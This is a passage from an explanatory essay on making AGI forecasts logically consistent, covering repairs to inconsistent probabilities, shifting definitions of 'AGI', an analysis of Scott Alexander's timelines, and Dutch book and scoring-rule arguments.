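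The forecast for top-level AI provides a stricter test of the 80%. If the analyst's job consists entirely of cognitive tasks, top-level AI could do it, so the probability for the job should be at least 60%, and 80% is well above that.

### Possible repairs

The analyst could make the remote-jobs forecast consistent by raising it from 55% to 60%, but this would imply no chance that AI will be able to do 90% of remote jobs without matching the best humans at everything. That is hard to believe, since most remote jobs don't require anyone to be the best in the world. Raising the forecast to 75% would leave a more plausible 15% chance of that outcome.

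Lowering top-level AI to 40% passes both tests, since 40% is below 55% and equals 15% + 25%. But it passes the paradigm test only if every new paradigm leads to top-level AI by the end of 2035, and none appears in a future where current methods would have been enough anyway. If only half of the new paradigms lead there in time, the most the analyst can give top-level AI is:

15% + (25% × 50%) = 27.5%

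Even if someone found a new paradigm in every future where current methods fall short, it would have to succeed in time in at least 53% of those futures (45 ÷ 85) to keep the analyst's forecast at 60%.

| Repair | What the analyst would then believe |
|---|---|
| Raise remote jobs to 75% and the new paradigm to 45% | A new paradigm is almost as likely as not, and always leads to top-level AI in time |
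| Raise remote jobs to 75% and current methods to 35% | Today's methods have better than a one-in-three chance, and any new paradigm always succeeds in time |
| Lower top-level AI to 40% | Top-level AI is less likely than not, and any new paradigm always succeeds in time |
| Lower top-level AI to 27.5% | Top-level AI is unlikely, and half of new paradigms succeed in time |

A computer could also repair the numbers by changing them as little as possible. The usual method, which minimises the sum of the squared changes, would split the 20-point shortfall equally among three numbers. Top-level AI would fall to 53.3%, current methods would rise to 21.7%, and the new paradigm would rise to 31.7%. The new numbers pass both tests, but the analyst would have changed three opinions without a reason.

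In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use an election to show why correcting inconsistent forecasts is difficult. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Changing both forecasts to 45% makes both more accurate if the true chances are 50% and 40%. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the change makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right.

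They suggest looking at the reasons behind each number. They trained a language model to read a GPT-5.1 forecaster's explanations alongside its probabilities and then revise related forecasts together. This reduced the forecaster's Brier score, a measure of error, by 9.3%. Without the explanations, the score fell by only 2.7%, about as much as with a mechanical repair.

The analyst can similarly decide which number to revise by asking where each came from. If the 60% came from headlines about AGI and the 25% from a careful study of how often AI has had major advances, the analyst should revise the 60%. The analyst should instead revise the 25% if it was a guess made on the spot and the evidence they have seen for top-level AI is strong.

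### When "AGI" has no fixed meaning

An audit like this is impossible if the analyst gives only a probability of "AGI" and hasn't settled on a meaning. The stated number is then a weighted average of the probabilities for each meaning:

stated P(AGI) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Each p is the probability of AGI under one meaning, and each w is the weight that meaning has in the forecaster's mind. The weights add up to 100%. Suppose the analyst has lowered top-level AI to 40% and wavers between three meanings:

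| Meaning of "AGI" | Probability by 2035 | Weight this year | Weight next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do my job | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Can do 90% of remote jobs | 55% | 30% | 30% |
| Top-level AI | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| **Stated probability of AGI** | | **64.5%** | **52.5%** |

Over the year, the analyst reads a lot about superintelligence and starts to use "AGI" mostly for top-level AI. The stated probability falls by 12 points, even though the analyst's expectations about machines haven't changed. A colleague might wrongly conclude that the analyst has become more sceptical.

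A shift in meaning can also hide a real change of mind. If good news about AI had raised the analyst's probabilities for all three milestones by 10 points during the same year, the stated number would still have fallen by 2 points, to 62.5%.

Forecasts with written criteria are less affected by gradual changes in what people mean by "AGI", because the criteria specify what a machine has to do. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasts for Metaculus's AGI questions have shortened from about 50 years to about five, even where the criteria include robotics. A change in what people mean by the term can't easily explain that.

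### Scott Alexander's forecast for knowledge work

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander defines AGI as AI "intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs" and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. His median is seven years after the year in the title of *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped to write, but he says he hasn't changed his mind. When the scenario came out, he gave only about a 20% chance that things would go that fast.

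Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 is a forecast of what AI could do. He separately forecasts the "diffusion gap", the time from an AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI actually doing half of them. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten. One reader argued that if he believed his AGI forecast, he should be willing to bet at matching odds that knowledge-work employment would be collapsing by the end of 2027. That bet also depends on how quickly employers adopt AI, so the AGI forecast doesn't commit him to those odds.

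Another reader multiplied the two 25% figures and got a 1/16 chance, or about 6%, that AI would be doing half of knowledge work by 2030. The multiplication rule for two events is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

Here A is AGI by the end of 2027 and B is a diffusion gap of less than three years. The reader used Alexander's overall 25% for B, which is correct only if a short gap is equally likely whether AGI comes early or late. Without that assumption, the chance of both A and B could be anywhere from 0% to 25%.

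Alexander's reasons suggest that early arrival and a short gap are linked. AGI might come early because AI speeds up AI research, and the same process could soon produce an AI capable of managing its own adoption, for example by doing the work of a company's IT department and planning staff training. If 40% of early arrivals had a short gap, the answer would be 10% instead of 6%. Early arrival may also make a short gap less likely. Alexander expects regulation to cause most of the long delays, and regulators would have had little time to prepare for AGI in 2027. If only 15% of early arrivals had a short gap, the answer would be just under 4%.

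Even with independence, the chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge work by the end of 2030 is higher than 1/16, because AGI could also arrive in 2028 and spread within two years. If arrival dates are spread evenly between 2027 and 2034, and short gaps evenly between zero and three years, these later arrivals add about 1.3 percentage points, for a total of roughly 7.6%. The reader's calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI takes over the easier half of knowledge work before it can do 90% of it.

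According to a footnote, the forecasts also assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. But Alexander thinks there is about a 40% chance that the US and China will negotiate a sound pause before AI passes the "point of no return", after which people could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks such a pause could last 20 to 50 years.

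His unconditional probability of AGI by 2034 is somewhere between 30% and 50%, leaving aside catastrophes, because a pause might begin before or after AGI arrives. Multiplying his 50% by 60% gives the lower bound, which assumes that every pause begins before AGI and delays it beyond 2034. The upper bound assumes that every pause comes after AGI. His unconditional median is therefore probably later than 2034.

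Alexander considers a similar multiplication. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% before he thought a pause was realistic. A 40% chance of a pause lowers his estimate only slightly, rather than to 12% (20% × 60%), because he thinks pauses are more likely in futures that would have gone well anyway and that a pause mostly postpones the danger.

He is less careful with his medians. He expects AI that is smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields to follow AGI after a median of four years. Because this is shorter than his ten-year median for the diffusion gap, he concludes that in most futures superhuman AI will come before ordinary AGI has finished spreading. The medians alone don't show that, as this invented example with the same medians illustrates:

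| Chance | Years from AGI to superhuman AI | Diffusion gap in years | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 10 | Superhuman AI |
| 35% | 4 | 3 | Diffusion |
| 35% | 20 | 10 | Diffusion |

Superhuman AI comes first in only 30% of these futures, but Alexander's other figures make his conclusion more plausible. If the two waits are independent and his probabilities are spread evenly between the dates he gives, superhuman AI comes first in roughly 60–70% of futures.

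### Betting against inconsistent odds

The traditional argument for consistency is that a bettor can exploit anyone whose probabilities are inconsistent. Suppose the policy analyst will buy or sell tickets that pay $100 if an event happens, at prices that match the original probabilities. A bettor sells the analyst a ticket on top-level AI for $60, buys one on 90% of remote jobs for $55, and keeps the $5 difference. If top-level AI arrives, the bettor owes $100 but also collects $100, because AI can then do the remote jobs too. If it doesn't arrive, the bettor owes nothing and still has at least the $5.

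The bettor can make more from the inconsistency about paradigms. The bettor sells the ticket on top-level AI for $60 and buys tickets on current methods for $15 and on a new paradigm for $25, which leaves $20. If top-level AI arrives, at least one of the tickets the bettor bought must pay $100, which covers the $100 owed on the ticket the bettor sold.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) builds on the statistician Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a finite set of probabilities is consistent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

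The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses some objections to the idea that inconsistency must cost the analyst money. The analyst can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bettor. A generous bettor could even reverse every bet, which would guarantee the analyst a profit.

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, avoid these objections by replacing bets with scores. In one common method, the penalty for each forecast is the square of its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. They prove that for any inconsistent forecast there is a consistent one with a lower total penalty, however events turn out. For the analyst's 60% and 55%, changing both to 57.5% is enough:

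| By the end of 2035, AI can do | Bettor's profit | Penalty for 60% and 55% | Penalty for 57.5% twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $5 | 0.6625 | 0.6613 |
| 90% of remote jobs only | $105 | 0.5625 | 0.5113 |
| Both | $5 | 0.3625 | 0.3613 |

The election example is consistent with this. Adjusting both numbers to a compromise always reduces the total penalty, but it can make one of them worse, and a repair based on good reasons may reduce the total much further.

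Consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. Nobody can make a Dutch book against that forecaster, but anyone who bets against the prediction will almost certainly win. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes several of their tests. The policy analyst could also pass every test here by giving all five events a probability of 1%, or all five 99%.

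More consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 language models about stock returns and ranked them by consistency and by accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. But making a forecaster more consistent may not make it more accurate. When Paleka and colleagues automatically adjusted a model's answers to remove contradictions, the answers became more consistent on the rules they had targeted, but the forecasts didn't reliably improve.
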